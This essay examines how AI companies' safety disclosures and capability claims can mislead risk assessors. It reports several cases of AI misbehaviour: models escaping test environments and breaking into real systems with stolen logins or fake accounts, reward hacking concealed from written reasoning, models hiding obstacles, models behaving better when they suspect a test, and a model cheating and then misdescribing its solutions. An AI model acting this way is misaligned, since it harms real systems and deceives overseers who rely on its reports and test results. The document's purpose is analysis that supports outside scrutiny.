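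OpenAI argued that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises where the solver has to retrieve hidden data. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI never specified what success rate would be sufficient. Google DeepMind did not state its thresholds for hacking either, though Stein-Perlman thought its scores were low enough to support its conclusion.

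Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which ones had decided its conclusions. When it released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it wrote that a biology test called LAB-Bench had become too easy for the results to rule out dangerous ability. In its report on the Claude 4 models, it dropped this warning and wrote only that the models were below the threshold.

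A pass mark has to be fixed before the test for a pass to count as evidence. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and a test passes 95% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones. After a pass, the chance of danger falls to

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 5%

If the company picks the pass mark after seeing the score, it can pass every model, safe or dangerous, so a pass leaves the chance that the model is dangerous at 20%. An assessor who assumes the mark was set before the test will put that chance at 5%, a quarter of what it should be.

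Stein-Perlman did not show that any company had moved a threshold after seeing a score, and the public record is too thin to reveal intent or haste. There is also an innocent explanation: nobody yet knows what score on a biology test corresponds to a real ability to help with a weapon. A company could still publish its provisional threshold and its reasons for choosing it. It may also have good reasons to revise a threshold, and readers can judge them better when it announces the revision. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists changes to its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons.

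### Omitted and late results

Reports often omit more about the circumstances of a test than about its score. *Audit Cards* (2025), a study of evaluation reports, found that most left out the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent releases with a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, and urged developers to be more open where reporting was still limited. Without these details, an assessor can't tell a strong test from a weak one and may give too much weight to a reassuring result.

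Companies also leave out some results. Google DeepMind mentioned that experts had tried to provoke dangerous answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro in open-ended biological testing, but it published results only from six multiple-choice tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 did "generally" better than its predecessor on three simulated computer networks. It gave no scores, although the predecessor had already got through two of the three. A missing result is more suspicious when readers know the test took place, as they did in both cases. Neither case shows why the company left the numbers out. One possible reason is that details of a biological test could help an attacker, though a bare score on a hacking exercise probably would not.

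The best-documented late disclosure of 2026 resulted from haste. On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth from January. The company said it had wanted to disclose quickly and had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, and that the search had missed a set of them. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR.

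For six weeks, anyone relying on Anthropic's count knew of only three of the four incidents. The company later searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before, and found no further cases as serious. The wider search makes deliberate concealment unlikely, but the fourth incident emerged only after an outside evaluator had become involved. Haste does not explain the earlier months, from January to the summer, when nobody at Anthropic seems to have known that the incident had happened.

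### Models in use before release

Developers use their most capable models internally before selling them, often for AI research, so a system card published at release may come after months of risk. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a large group of its agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen logins to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

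Charnock and colleagues examined the rules on how developers report their internal use of AI. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to manage catastrophic risk from internal use and submit quarterly summaries of their assessments. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to describe how they have used a model, including to develop other models. Neither specifies what information developers must provide about internal use or what they must make public. A company can comply with both without telling assessors how long its models work without human direction, or what share of the changes to its training process a human expert reviews.

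Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers have reasons not to disclose how they use their models internally. Details of internal use can reveal research strategy to competitors, including the existence of a new model long before its release. If rivals learned that a company had shifted computing power towards internal research, they might do the same. And a company that admits to giving its models a lot of autonomy invites scrutiny from regulators and the public. Charnock and colleagues think that publishing summaries and giving regulators fuller reports would deal with most of these worries, but they concede that some reputational risk would remain. They answer that identifying worrying uses is in the developer's own interest, because it can fix them early. That gives a company a good reason to look for problems, but no reason to tell anyone else what it finds.

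Companies disclose some of this voluntarily. Anthropic reported that its staff had used Mythos Preview widely late in its development and estimated an average fourfold gain in productivity. Before any release, it also published the model's benchmark results and reported a large increase in its hacking ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on internal deployment. The gap in reporting comes mostly from rules that let companies decide what to report, and the published evidence does not show that any developer has used those rules to hide a particular danger.

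### The dismissals at OpenAI

Findings can also go unreported because employees are afraid to pass them on. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, ABC News, 2026).

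The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in public posts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that talking to METR was his job and that he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and according to the letter, he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

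OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not describe what the three had done, but said that its work required a high degree of trust.

The public evidence is consistent with either account. A company that gives outsiders access to its systems needs rules about what staff may share, and an employee can break those rules with good intentions. A company could also use the rules to punish people who were too open. Nobody has identified a finding that OpenAI suppressed through these dismissals, and METR had published a detailed report on the break-in in late August. The case therefore does not establish that OpenAI intended to hide a risk.

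The effect on other staff depends less on who is right. The three wrote that they feared the company's communications about their dismissals had weakened a culture of open disagreement about safety. If employees know that colleagues lost their jobs over contact with an evaluator, but not what those colleagues did wrong, they are safer saying less. A clear public account of the violation would reduce that effect, though OpenAI might be unable to give one without exposing the information it wanted to protect. Guardedness would also make outside evaluations less useful, because Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview employees, and employees who worry about the consequences reveal little.

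### Bad news that companies publish

Developers disclose a good deal that makes them look bad. For example, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training error at Google. A penalty meant to discourage a model from reward hacking, which means getting a good grade without properly doing the task, was accidentally applied to the reasoning the model wrote down. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

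Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quoted more of Google's safety report. References to shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, while features of its solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. Anyone judging the model by its written reasoning would have thought it had greatly improved, when it had become somewhat worse. In a comparable run without the error, the references stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the fall.

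The following month, OpenAI published an unwelcome result in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, its announcement of two new models. In some tests, the models failed more often than an earlier model to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. The accompanying system card has a section bluntly headed "Blocker Deception". In its September system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' own behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents.

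Companies may also be selective about what they admit, disclosing what outsiders already know or what sounds harmless and withholding the rest. Some of the evidence is consistent with this. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes in detail how Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people in nine of 43 test runs, but Anthropic published it on 23 October, after AISI had reported the incident on 4 August. Google's embarrassing figures came from what it called a "small training run, not part of any production model".

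How much an admission reveals about a company's candour depends on whether the news would have come out anyway. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that a company is candid, and publishes every bad finding, or strategic, and publishes only those that outsiders would discover. If the chance of discovery is r, the probability that a company making an admission is candid is

1 / (1 + r)

When r is 0.9, an admission raises the assessor's confidence only from 50% to 53%. When r is 0.1, it raises it to 91%.

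By this measure, Anthropic's account of the AISI incident is weak evidence of candour, since the institute had already published. Google's result is stronger evidence, because outsiders had little chance of learning about a small internal training run. But it is not quite an admission against interest, because it also supports Google's policy of not penalising what its models write in their reasoning. The fourth Anthropic incident falls somewhere between these two, because Anthropic found it, but while preparing transcripts that METR was about to receive. Customers could have noticed the obstacles that OpenAI's models didn't mention, but they probably couldn't have measured how often this happened.

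The sceptic's reply is therefore stronger against some admissions than others. But even a selected admission can be true and important, so an assessor should raise the estimated risk of the behaviour that Google or OpenAI described, whatever the motive for describing it. The assessor should not assume, however, that a company that admits this much has admitted everything.

These disclosures also count against the idea that companies simply hide whatever looks bad. More plausibly, they publish many unflattering findings but do less to seek out, measure or explain those that would stop a release. Most of the documented failures are weak tests, unstated pass marks and hurried searches, which fit this pattern. An outsider can seldom tell whether a company neglected such work on purpose.

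### When a model suspects a test

Even a company that tests carefully and publishes everything can understate risk, because a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. Evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, has become common in the most capable models. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested, according to the Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

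The 96% figure does not mean that the model believed it was in a test 96% of the time, or that it behaved better as a result. Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to the effect of test awareness on behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) recounts that the company examined the model's internal workings and found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites a different measurement, in which Anthropic reported that the earlier Mythos Preview privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts. These percentages come from different tests and definitions, so they don't show a trend from 29% to 96%.

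What an assessor needs to know is how far awareness changes behaviour. Let w be the share of test runs in which a model suspects a test, and u the share in ordinary use. Let d be its rate of misbehaviour when it suspects nothing, and k the rate when it does. An honest test will then understate misbehaviour in ordinary use by

(w − u) × (d − k)

If the model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, d equals k and the error is zero, however often it suspects one. The error can be large if the model behaves much better when it suspects a test.

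An informal experiment suggests how much a model's behaviour can change when it is told it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available counterpart of Mythos 5.2, a task that tempts models to cheat. When one added line explained that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour, its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days, chose the wording change that had been most revealing in earlier tests, and called the result very tentative.

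Suppose a model misbehaves 34% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and 7% of the time when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs and in half of its ordinary work, the test would find misbehaviour in about 8% of runs, while the rate in ordinary use would be about 20%. A developer could report the 8% accurately and still make the risk look smaller than it is.

The same author came close to making this mistake. On a wider set of tempting tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated so rarely that it seemed "almost unbelievably honest", and the author at first assumed the few cases that automatic graders flagged were bugs. A closer look showed that the model had cheated in those cases and misdescribed its solutions. It also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws.

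Awareness can also make a model behave worse. In the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed, the model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to real systems. A model that treats its situation as an exercise may attack more freely than it would if it recognized the targets as real. In that case d is smaller than k, and tests overstate the danger in ordinary use. The direction of the error therefore has to be measured, and cheema's main criticism of Anthropic's system card is that it gives little or no estimate of the error's direction or size.

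If the developer is also misled, the error is scientific, but it becomes a disclosure error if the developer has evidence of the gap between d and k and leaves it out. Anthropic has published how often it detects awareness, and its August risk report lists possible undetected awareness as a limitation. An assessor who reads only the headline rates of misbehaviour will miss that warning.

Anthropic and the government tester AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested after the August incident, but they disagreed about why newer models did better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement should carry over to ordinary use if it comes from better training, but much of it may not if the newer models have only become better at recognising tests. Both explanations predict the same good scores,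 so more tests of the same kind won't show which is right.

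## How companies can make capabilities look greater

Customers and investors pay for capable models, so even a company reluctant to discuss dangers has good reason to publish its best scores. A flattering score can raise assessed risk because assessors treat it as a measure of what the model can do, and treat general ability as evidence of dangerous ability. For example, a model that is good at repairing software is probably also good at breaking into it.

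Something can go wrong at each step. Let S be the published score and S₀ the score of the model that people can actually use. Let a be the share of tested ability that carries over to real work, and b the share of real ability that carries over to harm. An assessor who guesses these shares as a′ and b′ overstates the danger by a factor of

(S / S₀) × (a′ / a) × (b′ / b)

If the published score is 2.5 times too high, and the assessor assumes that all of the tested ability carries over to work when only half does, the estimated danger is five times too high. Even if the company had published the correct score, the estimate would be twice as high as it should be. An assessor can also guess too low, which would offset some of the exaggeration.

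### The FrontierMath score

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25.2% of them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. No other model had solved more than about 2%. OpenAI released o3 the following April. When Epoch AI tested the released version, the model solved only about 10%, as Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3*.

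Most of the gap probably came from computing power. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in December that o3 passed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", which let a model do much more computation before it answers. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* describes 25% as a likely upper bound, from a version that used more computing power than the one OpenAI sold. Dataconomy adds that OpenAI had tuned the public model for chat and product use, and that Epoch AI's test setup may have differed. OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's 10%, but the company promoted the higher one.

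An assessor needed both scores, though the 10% was enough for a customer deciding whether to buy o3. The 25% score, which came from unusually strong elicitation, showed what OpenAI could do with its own model in December 2024 and roughly what others might do once that much computing became affordable. It inflated assessed risk only for someone who took it as a measure of the product on sale.

OpenAI's ties to FrontierMath made the score harder to trust. The public learned only on the day o3 was announced that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, and Epoch AI later acknowledged that it should have been more open about this. OpenAI also had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, though Epoch AI kept some back. There is no evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on them, and the extra computing explains the gap well enough, but outsiders could not rule out such training at the time.

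Even an accurate FrontierMath score is hard to interpret. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that the public cannot see the problems, some of which turned out to be unexpectedly easy for AI. A rise from 30% to 60% might mean that a model has begun to reason like a researcher, or only that it has solved more of the easy problems. Publishing the problems would settle which explanation is right, but developers could then train on them and spoil the test.

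By the end of 2025 the best score on FrontierMath was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. The best score when Tier 4 launched in July 2025 was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer separate the best models. An assessor who believed in December 2024 that public models could solve a quarter of FrontierMath overestimated them by about 15 percentage points, but was at most a year early. That error is serious for someone deciding which safeguards a model needs this month, but matters little when planning for the next five years.

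### Mathematical claims that outsiders can check

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", which are questions left open by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found answers that mathematicians had already published, but, as The Decoder reported, the wording suggested that it had produced the proofs itself. *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) called the post an embarrassing blunder. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that tracks the problems, called it "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it.

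Seven months later OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. This time, according to *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026), the company published supporting remarks from mathematicians, including Bloom. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes a companion paper in which nine leading mathematicians discussed the proof and confirmed it was correct. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it to one of the field's top journals "without any hesitation". Other mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks, and four of them, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.

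OpenAI had as much to gain from impressing people in October as in May, so its motive can't explain why one claim was wrong and the other right. A good check makes the motive almost irrelevant. Suppose a distrustful assessor gives a company's proof a 20% chance of being correct, and expert review catches 99% of false proofs and passes all true ones. After the proof passes, the chance that it is correct is

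0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 96%

A trusting assessor who began at 80% would end at 99.8%, so the two assessors would almost agree about the proof despite having disagreed sharply about the company.

The October claim failed on novelty. Checking novelty means searching the old literature, which is a separate task from checking correctness, and people with no commercial interest also forget to do it. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate working with a friend, posted what the two believed was the first solution to an Erdős problem produced entirely by an AI. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper, and Barreto admitted the mistake. By 4 January the pair had a solution to a different problem and had used software to verify its logic. Nobody could find an earlier proof of that one.

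However, a result that can be checked may never be checked. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read. An assessor can stop discounting a result for the company's motive to exaggerate only once a competent person or a proof-checking program has checked it.

A correct proof also does not show how often the model fails. Google DeepMind reported in May 2026 that its best agent had solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems. Readers could not have worked out this 2.5% success rate from the nine proofs alone. A list of successes, such as the ten further mathematical advances OpenAI announced in August, shows only what a model can sometimes do. For some dangers, occasional success is enough to cause concern, since an attacker who can recognise a working method needs to find it only once. But a proof about points in a plane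 is weak evidence that a model could help with a weapon, even if many mathematicians confirm the proof is correct.

### More code than software

Companies often cite how much code AI writes as evidence of their models' value. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of that code ends up in finished software. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and used Microsoft's internal records to see when each adopted AI tools. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many people who seemed not to use AI may have been using it privately.

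The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
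| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The researchers also found that the number of new apps across four large marketplaces had grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four.

Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks, because people still have to review changes and manage releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. Suppose a stage of production depends equally on the amount of code, x, and human effort, h. With this elasticity, its output is

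(½x⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

If x and h both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Increasing it tenfold raises output by 26%, and no amount of code would raise it further.

The table also shows why the share of code written by AI can make AI look more useful than it is. If a programmer writes as much by hand as before while total output rises 17.3-fold, AI is writing 94% of the code, yet the programmer may be releasing only 30% more software. The 75% that the UN panel quoted would require only a fourfold increase in total output. Even an accurate figure can therefore be a poor measure of how much AI has sped up a company's research.

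The study has limits. It is observational, although the researchers found no sign that adopters were already pulling ahead before they got the tools. It measured quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads, and it left out software that companies build for their own use, which would include most of an AI developer's code. Better models may also need less human review.

Applying the same discount to harm would be a mistake, because an attacker's program doesn't have to pass a colleague's review or win customers in an app store. Attackers face other obstacles, such as choosing a target and avoiding detection, and the GitHub data don't show how well AI removes those. A model could therefore add substantially to the number of attacks even if it adds few useful apps.

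### False claims to investors

Some companies have claimed to have AI that they did not have. In the United States the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, treats this as ordinary fraud. *The First Real Test* (2026), a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes several cases. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $225,000 and $175,000 to settle charges that they had advertised AI abilities they lacked. The former head of Kubient, an advertising company, pleaded guilty to criminal charges over claims about its fraud-detection software and went to prison for a year and a day. In January 2025 the SEC (2025) announced settled charges against Presto Automation over misleading statements about an AI product for taking drive-through restaurant orders.

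The largest of the AI cases concerns Nate, a shopping app. According to the SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), its founder, Albert Saniger, raised over $42 million by telling investors that AI completed purchases without human involvement, when contract workers were entering many of the orders by hand. The government alleges that the automation rate was "effectively zero". Saniger pleaded not guilty. As of June 2026, the law firm Quinn Emanuel expected this to be the first such case to proceed toward trial instead of settling, so no court had yet ruled on how far liability extends.

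These cases show that the motive to hype a product can lead companies to invent capabilities when investors can't check how the product works. They are poor evidence that hype inflates assessments of advanced AI, because none of the defendants builds frontier models and few risk assessors would rely on a shopping app's promotional claims.

Leading developers aren't cleared by their absence from the list either. True best scores and optimistic predictions are much harder to prosecute than a made-up success rate, which is a false statement of fact. Quinn Emanuel advises companies to take particular care with "concrete, verifiable metrics". A cautious company could follow that advice by publishing accurate numbers and exaggerating only in its forecasts.

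### Whose forecasts were too high or too low

An assessor who corrects for hype can overcorrect, and past forecasts give some idea of how likely that is. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts in relevant fields about future risks and technologies. Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the first 38 questions to resolve. On four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given the progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given it 24.6%.

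Epoch AI examined a later survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress during 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table combines results from both exercises.

| Forecasters | Question | Typical forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by mid-2025 | 2.3% chance | Happened in July 2025 |
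| Experts, 2022 | Same question | 8.6% chance | Happened in July 2025 |
| 2025 survey | Best score on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks | 62% | 82% |
| 2025 survey | Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| 2025 survey | Best score on FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| 2025 survey | OpenAI raises its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk level to "high" | 30% chance | Happened |
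| 2025 survey | Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The superforecasters expected green hydrogen and carbon capture to advance faster than they did, so general caution about technology does not fully explain their low AI forecasts. But scores on different AI tests tend to rise together, so the four low forecasts count as fewer than four separate mistakes. The 2025 group did better on benchmarks and was too optimistic about one of them. Its forecasts for hacking, biological and chemical danger, and revenue were much too low. It overestimated public concern, with a median forecast that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

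According to Epoch AI, forecasts of hacking scores were wrong because many respondents expected developers to avoid reporting high scores for fear of scrutiny. They adjusted their forecasts for concealment, but the companies published the scores. Overestimating OpenAI's reluctance to disclose may also explain a small part of the error on biological and chemical risk, but the main reason was that forecasters underestimated how much models could help non-experts. The biological and chemical outcome was OpenAI's own judgement of its models, so it is weaker evidence than the hacking test scores.

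When company leaders' forecasts have been wrong, they have mostly been too early. In December 2024 Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. At the end of 2025 the best system still failed about a quarter of the simple computer tasks in the OSWorld benchmark. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Seven months later, in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Redwood Research doubted that AI was writing 90% of code even at Anthropic. The Daring Fireball blog post *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited the forecast after a year. Its author had expected the forecast to look laughable by then, but decided that Amodei, though not exactly right, had been only somewhat too glib.

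Nobody can yet check the boldest predictions against outcomes. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared them with the views of a new panel of experts. Amodei expected systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, Sam Altman of OpenAI expected artificial general intelligence during Donald Trump's second term, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected it in five to ten years. The panel expected much slower progress. When the institute asked again in spring 2026, under a demanding definition, the median expert expected such systems to arrive in 2050, if they arrive this century.

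The comparison is rough because the Forecasting Research Institute set leaders' most striking remarks against the median of a careful survey. Comments on its *Introducing LEAP* show that it also later revised one headline result after readers found a mistake in the question's framing. The panel's industry members, about a quarter of whom worked at five leading AI companies, gave much the same forecasts as economists and policy researchers. If people in the industry saw evidence that justified their leaders' dates, their own forecasts would probably be earlier, though the sample is too small to say much about any one company.

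Independent experts also disagree about how much to trust a company's claims. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) asked experts when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the hardest in mathematics. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027. Experts who gave high forecasts often cited a statement by Hassabis that his company was close to solving one. Those who gave low forecasts generally didn't mention the statement or dismissed it as corporate talk, and one quoted the president of the institute that awards the prizes, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. Differences in how much the experts trusted the company may explain part of the wide gap between their forecasts.

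### Discounting everything a company claims

The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that readers should "almost entirely discount any claims made by the AI companies themselves" until someone independent has verified them. He was writing about Anthropic's warnings over the hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview.

For claims that nobody can check, this is close to right. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 25% chance that a new model is a large advance, and that the company would announce one 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were not. After the announcement the chance is

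(0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.6) = 33%

An assessor who ignored the announcement would stay at 25%, which is a tolerable error. It is worse to treat the announcement as a sign that nothing has changed and lower the estimate to 5%. Even an assessor who avoids that mistake is left with their earlier estimate, and people have often underestimated how well AI will do on tests.

Independent measurements in 2026 showed rapid progress. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In April 2026 the best model could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% success. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of the year. On 8 May, while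 the survey was still open, METR estimated the figure at 3 hours and 6 minutes for the model Newport had written about.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. By then, public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours with a 50% success rate. That figure isn't directly comparable with the one from May because it is based on new tasks and a lower success rate. METR's results and Epoch AI's finding that the hardest part of FrontierMath no longer separates the best models rule out the idea that recent progress is mainly marketing. They don't show how much of that ability carries over to finished work or to harm, and Newport's caution is more useful on that question.

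Verification can also take months. Epoch AI's result for o3 came 119 days after OpenAI's announcement. At the pace METR measured in 2026, the length of tasks that models can handle would more than double in that time, so an assessor who waited for verification would have a reliable figure for a model that newer ones had overtaken.

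## Whether companies stress danger to shape regulation

Newport told readers to discount Anthropic's warnings about its own model. Few companies talk about their products this way, and critics of AI developers have offered three explanations. The warnings may advertise the model's power, since a model that could break into a bank sounds worth buying. They may divert attention from harms that AI already causes. Or they may be an attempt at regulatory capture, in which the company frightens governments into adopting rules that burden its rivals.

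| Explanation | What the company would gain | What we should then see it do | Effect on assessed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Customers and investors who take danger as a sign of ability | Make vivid claims about what the model can do, keep selling it, and say little about misbehaviour that would worry a buyer | Inflates capability |
| Diversion | Less scrutiny of harms that people could already blame on it | Talk most about extinction when present harms are in the news, and report those harms thinly | Inflates distant risks and deflates present ones |
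| Capture | Rules that cost its rivals more than they cost the company | Lobby for strict rules that reach smaller rivals, and resist exemptions | Inflates danger across the industry while making the company's own safeguards look strong |

One company could be doing all three, and the danger could still be real. Makers of catalytic converters profited from limits on car exhaust, but the exhaust was still harmful. An assessor can use evidence about motive to decide how far to rely on a company's word, but not to estimate how large the danger is.

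Diverting attention from present harms could even lower the total assessed risk. If talk of extinction leads an assessor to raise the score for distant risks from 10 to 12, but also to neglect present harms and cut their score from 10 to 7, the total falls from 20 to 19.

### Bootleggers, Baptists and capture

The idea that an industry might welcome regulation comes from economics. George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). AI meets three conditions that, according to the same article, make regulatory capture more likely: the technology changes quickly, the industry knows more than its regulator, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

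Bruce Yandle, an economist then at the US Federal Trade Commission, explained in 1983 how such rules win public support. Some American states banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, also gained because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day each week. The Baptists were sincere and did not have to conspire with the bootleggers.

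Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, applied Yandle's pairing to AI in 2023. The fit is imperfect because in Yandle's story the people who campaign for regulation on moral grounds are not the ones who profit from it, whereas a developer that warns about its own models may do both. People on both sides of the debate tend to miss that the theory includes sincere campaigners, so finding some is not evidence against regulatory capture.

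*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as industry influence that results in a policy against the public interest. Successful lobbying for a good rule therefore doesn't count. The researchers listed 15 routes of influence, from campaign donations to friendships with officials. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with experts in government, academia and civil society, and asked which routes the AI industry was using. Agenda-setting, which means steering what policymakers discuss and how they frame it, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13, influence over academics in ten and control of information in nine.

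Stressing danger to shape regulation would count as agenda-setting, but the experts mostly described companies arguing that rules would hold back innovation or mean losing a race with China. Most of them feared that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy against competitors, and two of those doubted that this was happening. One said that AI developers had not yet commercialised their products and so were not trying to protect a market position. That reason no longer holds, because the leading developers now earn billions of dollars a year. The other said that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

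A former congressional staffer suggested a subtler motive, which is that a large company may want its existing practices written into law so that its competitors must spend money to catch up while it spends nothing more. Most of the interviewees did not think US policy was already captured.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, studied news coverage instead. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 articles. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private forum, and the other 75 came from Reuters, around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France between October 2023 and March 2025. The team found 249 instances of the mechanisms. In 49 of the articles, it also found arguments that served to justify capture. It sorted these into 11 families, none of which was a warning that AI is dangerous. The most common was that regulation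 stifles innovation, in 16% of articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15%.

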